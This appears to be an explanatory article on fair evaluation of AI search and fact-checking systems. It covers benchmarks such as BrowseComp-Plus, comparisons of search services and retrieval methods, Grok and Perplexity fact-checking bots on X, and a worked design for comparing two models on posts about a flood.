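### One collection for every model to search

BrowseComp-Plus gives every model the same documents but lets each write its own queries. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built it from the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer, and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. o3 returned nothing usable for 124 questions, and the team could not save all the pages for another 137. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005. They marked the passages that supported each clue and looked for new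 pages where o3's were not enough. They approved 830 questions.

A collection with only useful pages would be too easy to search. The team therefore had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and added the results as distractions. The collection has 100,195 documents, and a typical question has about six that support the answer and 76 that don't.

Chen and colleagues then paired ten models with different search methods over this collection. All ten used BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that ranks them by similarity of meaning. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

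| | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | +14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | +14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7 | 42.9 | +14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | +20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | +6.9 |

Nothing changed between the columns except the search method. Every model improved, and Claude Sonnet 4's score more than doubled. (*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to commercial search providers.)

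The better search method also changed the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.7 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with BM25 and 8.1 points behind with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With 830 questions, both differences are more than two standard errors. The change may be partly because Gemini searched less with the better method, about six times per question compared with nine for Claude.

Giving both models the same tool is fair in one sense, but the choice of tool can decide which model wins. The result of comparing Grok and GPT-5.5 through X's server, which lists no search by meaning, might not hold with a tool that offers it.

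### Separating what a model finds from what it does with it

Because the students labelled the supporting documents, a tester can count how many of them each model retrieved. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Claude Opus 4 retrieved 51 per cent of them and had an accuracy of 36.1 per cent, while gpt-oss-120b retrieved 53 per cent and had an accuracy of 42.9 per cent. The two models found similar shares of the evidence, so most of the seven-point gap in accuracy probably comes from how they used it or from what they already knew.

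Chen and colleagues also put all the supporting documents for each question in GPT-4.1's prompt. It answered 93.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4 per cent when it had to search using the better method. GPT-4.1 can evidently answer nearly all these questions once it has the right pages, and its low score when searching comes mainly from not getting them.

Some of that shortfall is due to the search tool, so the original score of 35.4 per cent understates GPT-4.1's capability. The tool showed only the beginning of each document, and for about one question in seven the answer appeared only later in the documents. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, it scored 43.6 per cent. In a separate test, a second model reordered the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 saw them, which raised its score to 47.1 per cent.

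### A dated archive for forecasting

For *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a searchable collection of 18.8 million news articles. A model forecasting on a given date can search only articles dated up to that day. The team tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, at several dates for each event. Unlike in Prophet Arena, the models did not see the market's prices, so they couldn't score well by copying them.

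Searching the archive improved the Brier score of all 12 models, by between 0.096 and 0.197. (These scores add up the errors over every possible outcome, so they are higher than Prophet Arena's.) GPT-5.6 Sol improved the least, from 0.650 to 0.554, but still had the best score. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.698 to 0.564, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 0.048 to 0.010.

gpt-oss-120b gained the most from search, but part of its gain is an artefact of the scoring. With search, 19 per cent of its forecasts were unusable, and the team replaced each of those with equal probabilities for every outcome. Equal probabilities scored 0.771 on average (lower is better), compared with the model's 0.896 without search, so failing to answer could improve its score.

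### What a stored collection leaves out

In *Forecast-Dojo*, the market scored 0.498, still better than every model, and its lead grew as events approached their end. Between the first and last third of an event, the market's score improved by 0.159 and the models' average by 0.064. Ye and colleagues note that traders may have had information from outside the archive. If so, part of the models' shortfall comes from the archive's limits rather than poor forecasting.

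The news summaries in Prophet Arena were not stored years in advance, but the models still lost ground to the market in the last few hours before an outcome, when traders took in breaking news faster than the models did. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the final three hours because access to fresh information mattered more then than reasoning. That is sensible in a test of reasoning, but an emergency agency would want Grok's access to X during those hours, and a test without them can't measure how much that access helps.

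A stored collection is also much smaller than a live source, so a model searching it has fewer wrong pages to get through. The BrowseComp-Plus collection has 100,195 documents, far fewer than the web, and students have checked that the right ones are there. GPT-5 scored 70.1 per cent on this collection with the better search method, compared with 59.9 per cent when it searched with Google's interface.

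Chen and colleagues tested the effect of collection size by adding general web pages until there were about 9.8 million documents. They conclude that the search methods and models kept the same order. However, Qwen3-32B's gain from the better search method shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, because its score with BM25 rose while its score with the better method fell. They ran this test only on two weak models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's gain of 14 points would hold in a collection that large.

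Some sources are hard to store. BrowseComp-Plus removed 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps, because saved pages can't replace a service that calculates answers on request. X Search has the same problem to a lesser degree. A tester can save posts and threads, but would have to rebuild the "Top" ranking and the search by meaning, and these might work differently from the originals.

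### When a contestant gathers the evidence

o3 proposed the original evidence for BrowseComp-Plus and was then one of the models tested on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour pages that o3 finds easily. The students replaced many of its pages, but questions could also drop out when o3 failed to find evidence and the students couldn't make up for it. The surviving questions may therefore suit o3, and perhaps other OpenAI models with similar search habits.

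GPT-5 and o3 took the top two places, although they might have done so even if o3 had not helped gather the evidence. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, did no better than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4, which is some evidence against a large advantage for all OpenAI models. A more direct check would compare the models on questions where the students kept o3's pages and on questions where they replaced them. If o3's lead were smaller on the second group, its role in gathering the evidence would be a likely reason.

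*UniACE* (2026) has a similar weakness. To restore questions that BrowseComp-Plus had left out, it used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to find new pages for them. Any later comparison that includes either model would test that model partly on evidence it had found itself.

In Prophet Arena, GPT-4o gathered the evidence and wrote all the summaries, but this gave it no obvious advantage. It ranked 16th, counting the market as a competitor. It may still have benefited from using its own summaries rather than another model's, but the study did not test this. Similarly, if a tester stores the posts that Grok found and gives them to GPT-5.5, Grok may have an advantage. Storing posts found by both models, along with some that neither found, would reduce this problem.

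### How stored evidence ages

Saving web pages protects a test only from changes made after the pages are saved. According to *UniACE*, a substantial portion of the original BrowseComp questions had become unsolvable because pages had moved, changed or disappeared.

The stored pages stay the same, but new models are trained on more recent data. A model trained on data from autumn 2026 could give many of the facts that Walters and colleagues chose without reading the pages, so comparing its score with Luna's would be unfair. GPT-5 could already answer 26 per cent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching.

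A collection built long after the event can also let in later information. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering tasks, gives models search results capped at a past date. Only 3 of 300 searches for research papers, and 1 of 300 for code libraries, returned anything that was from after the date or impossible to date. In a further check, a model used the capped results to forecast 150 Polymarket questions and only matched the market. With a simple filter on publication dates instead, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score, presumably because later information had slipped through.

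But the cap did not restore the search engine's ranking from that date, so the results still slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent afterwards, about as much as live search does. If 2017 hurricane posts collected today through X's search had the same bias, every model would get the same advantage. The comparison between models might still be fair, but all their scores would be higher than during a real storm.

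## Keeping the model and changing its data source

Testers can compare models by giving each one the same stored collection of evidence. To test the effect of the data source instead, they keep the model, its prompt, its tools and its limits the same and change only where its information comes from. If the score then changes by more than chance would explain, the difference can't come from a better or worse model.

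Such a test might put the same questions to Grok 4.3 with X Search, with Web Search, and with both. The hurricane rerun was a small version of this test, because it measured the effect of access by comparing Grok with itself. Two studies from 2026 each kept one model and changed its data source, though neither used social media posts. The share of correct answers hardly changed in one study and rose from 2 to 72 per cent in the other.

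### One agent and three search services

In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Sriram Selvam and Anneswa Ghosh gave a GPT-5.4 agent 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a set written so that search results tend to conflict or be unhelpful. The agent could search the web through Brave, Tavily or Firecrawl, three companies that sell search results to developers.

Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. In each of up to ten rounds, the agent could answer from these results, search again or open a page. The same program fetched pages for every search service, so the services differed only in the results they returned.

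A second model, Kimi K2.6, then read each result the agent had seen and judged whether it contained enough information to answer the question. One of the researchers checked 180 of these labels and agreed with 94 per cent of those that were clear enough to judge.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with supporting evidence before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
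| Further questions with support only after it opened a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions on which it tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Average tokens of search results per question | 8,968 | 5,928 | 3,028 |

Brave returned supporting evidence on nearly twice as many questions as either rival before the agent opened any pages. Its lead of 14 questions is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval is 4 to 24 against Tavily and 6 to 22 against Firecrawl. The agent also opened pages less often when it searched with Brave, so similar accuracy came from different behaviour, as in GPT-5.6 Luna's live and stored runs. A developer who saw only the first row would miss these differences and might buy the cheapest service.

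The agent wrote its own queries, so differences between queries might account for some of the difference in evidence. On 74 questions, however, its first query was identical with all three services. Brave's results for those queries contained supporting evidence on 20 questions, Tavily's on 10 and Firecrawl's on 7.

Brave also sent about three times as much text as Firecrawl. Per thousand tokens of results, Firecrawl supported more questions than Brave (0.053 against 0.033). Brave's lead may therefore come from longer snippets rather than better pages. A customer can reasonably count longer snippets as part of the product, but a researcher comparing the searches themselves would have to cut all results to the same length.

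Which service looks best also depends on how many results the agent reads. Tavily was better at putting useful results at the top. An agent that looked only at the first result of its first search would have had supporting evidence on 9 questions with Tavily, 5 with Brave and 2 with Firecrawl, although the gap between 9 and 5 could be chance. An agent that reads fewer results might therefore do best with Tavily, even though Tavily gave the tested agent less evidence than Brave did.

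### Why more evidence did not bring more correct answers

The published counts make it possible to split the correct answers by whether the agent had supporting evidence before it opened a page:

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with early support | 14 of 30 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Correct without early support | 11 of 70 | 17 of 84 | 18 of 84 |

Brave led to six more correct answers than its rivals in the first row and six or seven fewer in the second, so the totals match.

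Across all three services, the agent answered 48 per cent of questions correctly when it had early support and 19 per cent when it didn't. Even if the support caused the whole difference, 14 more supported questions would add only about four correct answers, and a test of 100 questions is too small to detect a difference of that size. The confidence interval for the difference in correct answers between Brave and Tavily runs from nine fewer to nine more, and Selvam and Ghosh stress that they have not shown the services to be equally accurate. Brave's extra evidence may therefore have helped, even though the totals are equal.

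Many correct answers apparently came without a supporting page. With Firecrawl, the agent answered 26 questions correctly. It had early support for 8 of those answers and found support after opening a page on only 3 other questions. For at least 15 correct answers, then, Kimi found no single result that was enough to support the answer. The agent may have combined clues from several results, which Kimi judged one at a time, or Kimi may have overlooked something.

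GPT-5.4 may also have been able to answer some questions from its training data, since 61 of the 100 have answers that date from before 2024. This would make the three services look more alike than they are. A closed-book run would test for it.

The agent also failed to use evidence it had. With Brave, it was wrong on 16 of the 30 questions with early support. One of those 16 questions was how many times Blake Shelton had won as a coach on the television contest *The Voice* between 2015 and 2023. The answer is five, and a snippet from Brave listed the five winning seasons. But other snippets gave his overall total of nine wins, and the agent answered nine without opening a page. It also answered nine with the other two services.

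### Different questions behind the same total

The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave and 25 with Tavily, but only 14 of these were the same questions. Across all three services, it answered 10 questions correctly with every service, 12 with exactly two, 22 with only one, and 56 with none.

At least one service therefore led to a correct answer on 44 questions, 18 more than the best single service. This count excludes questions where the agent saw good evidence but still answered incorrectly. Selvam and Ghosh present 44 as a ceiling because it depends on choosing the best service for each question after seeing the results, and they have no method for telling in advance which service will work.

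The services may have little to do with that ceiling. The study ran the agent only once per service, and an agent with three attempts at a hard question will sometimes get it right by luck. Suppose the services were interchangeable, and the agent always got 8 questions right, had a 35 per cent chance on each of 50 others, and never got the remaining 42. It would then answer 25 or 26 questions correctly per run on average. It would get about 10 questions right in all three runs, 12 in two and 22 in only one, which is the pattern in the study.

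Chance may not explain everything. Selvam and Ghosh set the model's temperature to 0, which makes its outputs vary less, and its first queries were often identical. The agent's answers may not vary enough to fit a 35 per cent chance on half the questions. Three runs with Brave alone would help to settle this. If they also led to a correct answer on about 44 questions, adding a second service would help no more than making another attempt with the same one.

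### A retrieval method that changed the result

A change of source should matter more when the model can't already know the answers. Ghawate (2026) tested this in *FinRCA-Bench*, using the accounts of an invented company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to explain why payments did not match bank records. Each case had one of 15 causes, such as a duplicate invoice, or no fault at all. The evidence was among 155,391 records that the model could not have seen in training.

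Ghawate kept the model, prompt and settings the same and changed only the program that chose records for the model. One program picked the 40 records whose text was closest in meaning to a description of the case. The other started from the transaction in question and followed stored links up to three steps, for example from an invoice to the entry that assigned a payment to it, and then to the payment.

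| | Similar text | Stored links |
|---|---|---|
| Required records found (average per case) | 0.83% | 77.70% |
| Correct diagnoses | 9 of 439 (2.05%) | 318 of 439 (72.44%) |
| Cases the model declined for lack of evidence | 428 | 46 |
| Average number of records supplied | 40 | 19.6 |

The model's access to the company's data changed, but the data stayed the same because both programs chose from the same records. Links between posts also matter on X. A reply that reads "same here since noon" shares no words with a question about power cuts, but a tool that opens whole threads can reach it through the post above it.

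The gain of 70 points is partly due to how weak the first program was. It used no keyword matching and followed no links, and nearly all of the 40 records it supplied were irrelevant. Ghawate says the most important missing comparison is with a method that combines several kinds of search. On a separate set of 416 cases, a simpler program that followed only direct links found 69 per cent of the required records, while the full method found 79 per cent. Most of the improvement in retrieval may therefore come from following links at all. Ghawate did not test how well the model diagnosed cases from the simpler program's records.

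The scoring also makes the gain larger because it counts declining to answer as a wrong diagnosis. A third of the benchmark's cases have no fault, so a program that always answered "no fault" would score about 33 per cent if the test cases have the same mix. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2 per cent because it declined to answer rather than guess, as a finance department would want. A model that guessed more often would probably have started from a higher score and gained less from the better records. That would be an interaction in the sense used earlier.

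### Whether missing records caused the remaining errors

Ghawate attributes 95 of the errors that remained with the better program to missing records and 15 to the model's reasoning. These counts don't show that missing records caused all 95, because the model also made errors when it had enough evidence. By the benchmark's standard, the program found enough evidence in 79 of the cases that the model completed, and the model was right in 64 of them (81 per cent). With incomplete evidence, it was right in 254 of 349 cases (73 per cent). If it would have failed in 19 per cent of those 349 cases even with complete evidence, about 66 of the 95 errors would have happened anyway.

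However, 69 of the 95 errors come from three categories in which the model never gave the right diagnosis. In one of them, a bank transaction is missing from the company's books, and a program can't follow a link to a record that does not exist. Poor retrieval is the natural explanation for these 69.

Outside those three categories, the model was right in 254 of 280 cases (91 per cent) with incomplete evidence. It did better on these than on cases with complete evidence, perhaps because they were easier. For most kinds of fault, the benchmark's list of required records seems to include some that the model can do without, a possibility that Ghawate also raises. To find out how much a missing source lowered accuracy, a tester would have to supply the missing records and rerun the failed cases.

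### Fact-checking bots on X

Selvam and Ghosh could swap search services, and Ghawate could swap retrieval programs. Someone comparing two finished products usually can't do this, because the model, instructions, search tools and timing all change together.

Users of X can reply to a post and ask Grok or Perplexity whether it is true, and a bot answers in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. The February 2026 version of the paper also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot did,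 at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

A later version, from September 2026, has a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and two more authors. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report its main comparison, which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. The 1.4-point difference is well within what chance could produce. Wack and Warren name the model but do not say whether the researchers reached it through the bot or the API, so the 57.9 per cent figure should not simply replace the 54.5 per cent one.

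The fact-checkers' agreement with one another is 4.7 points lower in the later version, which is more than the gap between the two bots in February. Whether a bot is "nearly as good as a human" depends on which posts are used and which fact-checkers it is compared with.

Agreement also depends heavily on how many categories people can choose from, so agreement of around 60 per cent doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the ratings are wrong. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies by whether Grok had called the post true, false or mixed, or had declined to judge it. The two raters agreed on 84 per cent of the replies, but on 99 per cent of those that both had put under true or false. They disagreed mostly about what counts as mixed.

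### What the API result can and cannot show

In the February results, the Grok bot, which works on X itself, did worse at judging posts on X than a Grok model that a researcher called from outside the platform. Perplexity's bot was also slightly closer to the fact-checkers than Grok's, even though Perplexity doesn't own X. That gap was 3.2 points on 100 posts, which is too small to rank the two bots. These results are evidence against assuming that a platform's own product has an advantage on the platform's posts.

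Comparing the Grok bot on X with the Grok API doesn't measure what access to X contributes, because the two differ in other ways. xAI writes the bot's instructions and chooses its model and tools. A developer who calls the API makes those choices and can turn on X Search, which gives the API access to X's data too. A newer model, a clearer prompt or a longer search could each produce higher agreement.

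Timing may be an even bigger problem. In a sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren found that Grok typically replied within about a minute. Community Notes, which are corrections that X users write and rate, took longer to appear. Of the 968 posts in their final sample that eventually carried a note, only 55 had one before the first request to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request.

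If researchers send the same posts to an API weeks later, a model with search can find the Community Notes, the news reports and perhaps a published fact-check. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, an observational study of Grok, suggests that this delay could matter. It found that Grok's accuracy on political misinformation was lowest when a false claim first appeared and improved as experts weighed in. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) gives a single example, in which Grok's answers about a video improved after a Community Note appeared.

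The API versions may have agreed more with the fact-checkers because they had better data, even though only the bot was on the platform. An emergency agency would face the same problem as the bot, because it needs answers in the first hour, when there are few corrections for any model to find.

It is also hard to reconstruct what Grok read. Only 30.4 per cent of the replies that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent offered no evidence. By August 2026, 11.5 per cent of the posts that users had asked about were no longer available, so a later rerun could not include them.

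### One name for several products

The two bots also receive different questions. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true for Perplexity. If one bot called more posts false, its users might have asked about more false posts. A fair comparison has to use posts that both bots rated. The bots agreed on 52.6 per cent of those posts and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6 per cent.

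Wack and Warren found much higher agreement between the same two companies' models. They gave a sample of posts to Sonar, a Perplexity model that searches the web, and it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. These figures leave out posts that Grok had called mixed and posts that Sonar could not resolve, which probably explains much of the difference from 52.6 per cent. The posts also came from a different year, and Sonar was not answering as a bot on X. The higher agreement therefore does not show that Grok and Perplexity had converged.

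A product can change under the same name. Wack and Warren note that at busy times the Grok bot now answers only paying subscribers, a limit that did not exist when they collected their data. The same test a few months later would sample different users, and perhaps different posts, even if xAI had not changed the model.

AI companies object when testers treat one route to a model as equivalent to another. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and some repeated the misinformation. OpenAI and Google responded that tests through an API do not represent their consumer products. They have a point, and for the same reason, an agency that plans to build Grok into its own software through the API can't rely on a score for the bot on X.

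Full Fact asked the models about the claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and got misinformation both times. Better evidence had become available, but at least some of the models either did not find it or did not use it.

### Changing only a fact-checker's evidence

Researchers can also test fact-checking while keeping the model fixed. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models had to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They did poorly when relying on training alone, and even with web search, but did better when the researchers supplied curated evidence.

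This is better evidence about the role of data than comparing the Grok bot with the API, because the researchers could change what a model read without moving it to another product. But the size of the gain depends on how close the supplied evidence is to the answer key. A PolitiFact article about a claim would nearly give away PolitiFact's rating, whereas a model given the original speech or statistics would still have to check the claim itself. The gain from curated evidence therefore doesn't show how much a live feed of posts would add, since posts are neither selected for relevance nor checked.

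A tester could apply the same method to Grok by sending each new post to one API version four times with the same prompt and limits, once with X Search, once with Web Search, once with both, and once with neither. Sending all four within a few minutes would keep the state of the news the same. Comparing X Search alone with neither tool would show what X's data adds to Grok's prior knowledge. Comparing both tools with Web Search alone would show what that data adds for a user who can already search the web, which could be much less.

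## How to design and report a fair comparison

Suppose a river flooded a town last week, and the agency that handled the emergency wants to compare two models on X posts about it. Model A can search X through its provider's tool, as Grok can, and Model B can't. (The flood, the models and their scores are invented.) Running every test described so far would be expensive, so the agency should first write down which question it wants to answer. "Which product should our staff use?" and "Which model reads posts better?" require different tests.

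The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, gives the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators should decide why they are testing and define what they want to measure before they choose or run a test. The Network also considers it best practice to write down the plan before collecting data. The agency's plan would include the scoring rules, the number of runs and the reasons for discarding a run.

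### Questions, posts and prompts

The agency's staff write 100 questions, each with one answer that they can check, such as which bridge closed first or when the hospital's power came back. They avoid yes-or-no questions because those are easy to guess. They take the answers from road-closure logs and the power company's records, because using posts that Model A had found would favour Model A.

The staff also build a file of posts using a fixed rule, for example every post that contains a local place name and a word about flooding. Two people then mark which questions can be answered from the file. If a model given only the file still answers many of the other questions correctly, it must be guessing well, using prior knowledge or searching when it shouldn't.

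A prompt that suits one model may handicap the other. The Network recommends that evaluators refine prompts on items that don't count towards the final scores. The agency could refine its prompts on an earlier flood, spending the same effort on each model. The scoring rules should be the same for both models, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to find out how well each model can do.

### Choosing the runs

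There are four conditions to choose from:

| Condition | What each model receives |
|---|---|
| As sold | The question, the file of posts and the product's usual tools |
| Same posts | The question and the file, with all search off |
| Platform data | The question, the file and access to X's data, with web search off |
| No evidence | The question only, with all search off |

In the third condition, Model B can either get X's data through X's own server or read the posts that Model A found. The fourth condition is a closed-book run.

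Few evaluators need all eight combinations of model and condition. The next table lists claims an evaluator might want to make and the runs that would support each.

| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| "Product A answered more questions about this flood than Product B." | Both as sold |
| "Model A reads these posts better than Model B." | Both on the same posts, and both without evidence to check for prior knowledge |
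| "Access to X helps Model A." | Model A on the same posts and with platform data |
| "Buying X's data would help Model B." | Model B on the same posts and with platform data |
| "Access to X helps Model A more than Model B." | Both models on the same posts and with platform data |
| "Model A searches X better than Model B." | Both with the same search tool, and each reading the posts that the other found |
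| "The models got their answers from the posts." | Both on the same posts and without evidence |
| "The two models are equally good at reading these posts." | Both on the same posts, with enough questions for an equivalence test |
| "Model A will do better in other floods." | Both as sold, on questions about many floods |

An agency that only wants to choose a product can stop after the first row. The as-sold runs can't replace the platform-data runs because a product may also search the web, so a higher score could reflect information from a news site instead of X.

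With 100 questions, two models, four conditions and three runs of each, the full design takes 2,400 requests. Before starting, the agency should try about five questions in every condition to check that the tools work and the logs are complete.

### Checking that search is off

The same-posts and no-evidence runs have little value if a model can still search. Turning off the search setting helps, but it doesn't prove that no search took place.

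Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested how well five models knew the official conservation records of 21,955 species. Uryu disabled Grok 3's web search so that every model would rely on its training, and recorded version numbers and access times, but does not describe a separate check that the setting worked. The scores are some evidence that it did. GPT-4.1 was the best at naming a species' conservation status, at 42.8 per cent, so Grok scored no higher than that, and a model looking up species on the Red List would probably have scored much higher.

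Testers can't always tell whether a model is using tools or the internet. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The team tries to leave out models known to use tools or the internet. But when it calls a closed model through an API, it can't see whether the company has added tools or passed the question to another system, and it concedes that "complete certainty is not possible". Other settings can be hidden too. Some companies that host open models, for instance, may run compressed versions without saying so.

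Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, checked the answers for search citations. They sent GPT-5.6 Terra 2,010 requests for recommendations, such as the best primary care doctor in Denver, once with web search off and once with it on. With search off, no answer contained a citation from a search. With search on, answers averaged between 3.2 and 4.5 links, depending on the kind of service. The requests cost $20 without search and $163 with it.

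The search setting also changed the recommendations. With search off, 11 per cent of the recommended doctors matched a clinician listed in that city, compared with 64 per cent with search on. For hospitals, the figure rose only from 48 to 53 per cent, so a tester who used only hospital questions might have thought the setting had no effect. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that an audit reporting one accuracy figure for a model measures "a configuration, not a capability".

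To confirm that Grok answered without searching, the tester should check the separate list of sources and the usage record, which counts web searches, X searches and fetched posts. With search off, the list should be empty and all the counts should be zero. A lack of links in the answer is weaker evidence because, according to xAI, Grok doesn't always include them, even when the developer has enabled them. Disconnecting the tester's own computer from the internet would not prevent searches, because xAI runs its built-in search tools on its own servers.

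The agency can add control questions that a model could hardly answer without searching, such as questions about 20 minor posts that the town library and local shops published that morning. It should ask them with search both on and off. If Model A can't answer them with search on, they are poor controls. If it answers most of them with search on and none with search off, the search setting probably works.

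A model that could answer 14 per cent of control questions would still have about a one in 20 chance of missing all of them in a set of 20. With 60 questions, a model that could answer about 5 per cent would have the same chance of missing them all. Spreading the controls through the test also helps, because a provider could change a setting partway through. But no set of controls can rule out a hidden tool that runs only for other subjects. For a closed model, it is more accurate to report "the usage record showed no searches" than "the model had no access".

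The agency should also check that search works in the runs that are supposed to have it. Jeong and colleagues told models to search the platform "if available", which allows a model to answer without searching. If Model A does this for some questions, those answers should still count towards its score, since staff using the product would get them too. The agency should report how often this happened.

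### What to record

A score is hard to interpret later if nobody knows which version of a model produced it or what the model read. For each request, the agency should save the following:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and instructions | A company can change a model without changing its name |
| Route (API, app or bot) and hosting company | The same model may answer differently |
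| Time of the request, in UTC | Posts appear and disappear |
| Every search query | Shows whether a poor score began with a poor search |
| IDs of the posts returned, in order | Allows the other model to read the same posts |
| Pages and threads opened | Shows whether the model read beyond the previews and whether it saw later replies |
| Numbers of searches and fetched posts | Shows whether search was on or off |
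| Full answer and version of the scoring program | Allows someone else to score it again |

The route used to reach a model can affect its answers a lot. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, put the same questions to the same model through its API and through a command-line program, and the two sets of answers agreed only 64 to 79 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement may be the usual variation between runs, so an agency that wants to measure the route's effect should also repeat the questions through one route.

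The scoring program can also change a model's measured accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from a model's text. The model's measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23 to 57 per cent, although the text was the same.

### Why the runs should alternate

In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh ran all 100 questions with Brave between 06:49 and 07:24 UTC, then with Tavily, and then with Firecrawl from 08:32. They acknowledge that this order doesn't fully separate the effect of the search service from that of the time. Two hours probably made little difference to questions with settled answers.

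The difference could be much larger for a recent flood. Suppose the agency runs Model A on Monday and Model B on Tuesday, and on Monday night the county posts a full list of the roads that closed. Model B may score higher only because it ran after the list was posted. Running each model ten times on its own day would not remove this advantage.

The agency should instead send each question to both models in every condition within a few minutes, in random order, before moving to the next question. New posts will then affect both models about equally. The runs without search should be in the same rotation, even though their evidence doesn't change, because a company might update its model during the test.

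Alternating is worthwhile even with a date limit on searches, because X Search doesn't apply the limit to threads, and posts can disappear during the test.

### Comparing the models question by question

Since both models answer the same questions, the agency should subtract Model B's score from Model A's on each one, so that much of the difficulty cancels. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for such a paired comparison, which is

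standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of questions)

With one run per question, the difference on each question is 1 if only Model A is right, −1 if only Model B is right, and 0 otherwise. In the test of search services, the agent was right on 11 questions only with Brave, on another 11 only with Tavily, and had the same result with both on the other 78. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.47, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±9 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would widen it to about ±12.

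A report should also give, for each model, the number of questions that only that model got right. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems, and their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points. But about 9 per cent of the problems were solved only by the first version, and nearly as many only by the second. If its two models get different questions right, the agency might want to use both.

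### Several runs, and several floods

Three runs of 100 questions do not make 300 independent observations, because a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. The agency should average the runs for each question before comparing the models.

Zhou and colleagues found that treating the five attempts at each problem in their programming test as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting scores on new problems. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

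They recommend doing two or three runs to see how much the answers vary, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. In their data, repeating runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs. A question about the flood takes time to write and check, so three runs seem reasonable.

Questions about one flood are also related. Perhaps Model A's search works well in a town where many people use X, which would help it on most of the 100 questions at once. The interval of ±9 points applies to other questions of the same kind about this flood and is probably too narrow for floods in general. To make a claim about floods in general, the agency needs questions about several and has to treat each flood as a group. When the groups are the same size, the variance grows by a factor of

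1 + (questions per flood − 1) × correlation within a flood

The correlation here is between the differences on two questions about the same flood. With 20 questions on each of five floods and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The interval widens by the square root of 2.9, from ±9 to about ±15. Even ±15 is too optimistic, because five floods are too few to measure the variation between floods well. Adding a sixth flood would generally help more than adding 20 questions about the first five.

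### When "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose Model A answers 62 questions correctly and Model B answers 60 on the same posts. The difference is 2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −7 to 11. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes a 10-point lead for Model A, which the agency would care about.

Jung and An handle a similar result well. One of their training methods beat another by 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.0. They concluded that they could rule out a gain of more than 2 points but not a smaller one, and they did not call the methods equal.

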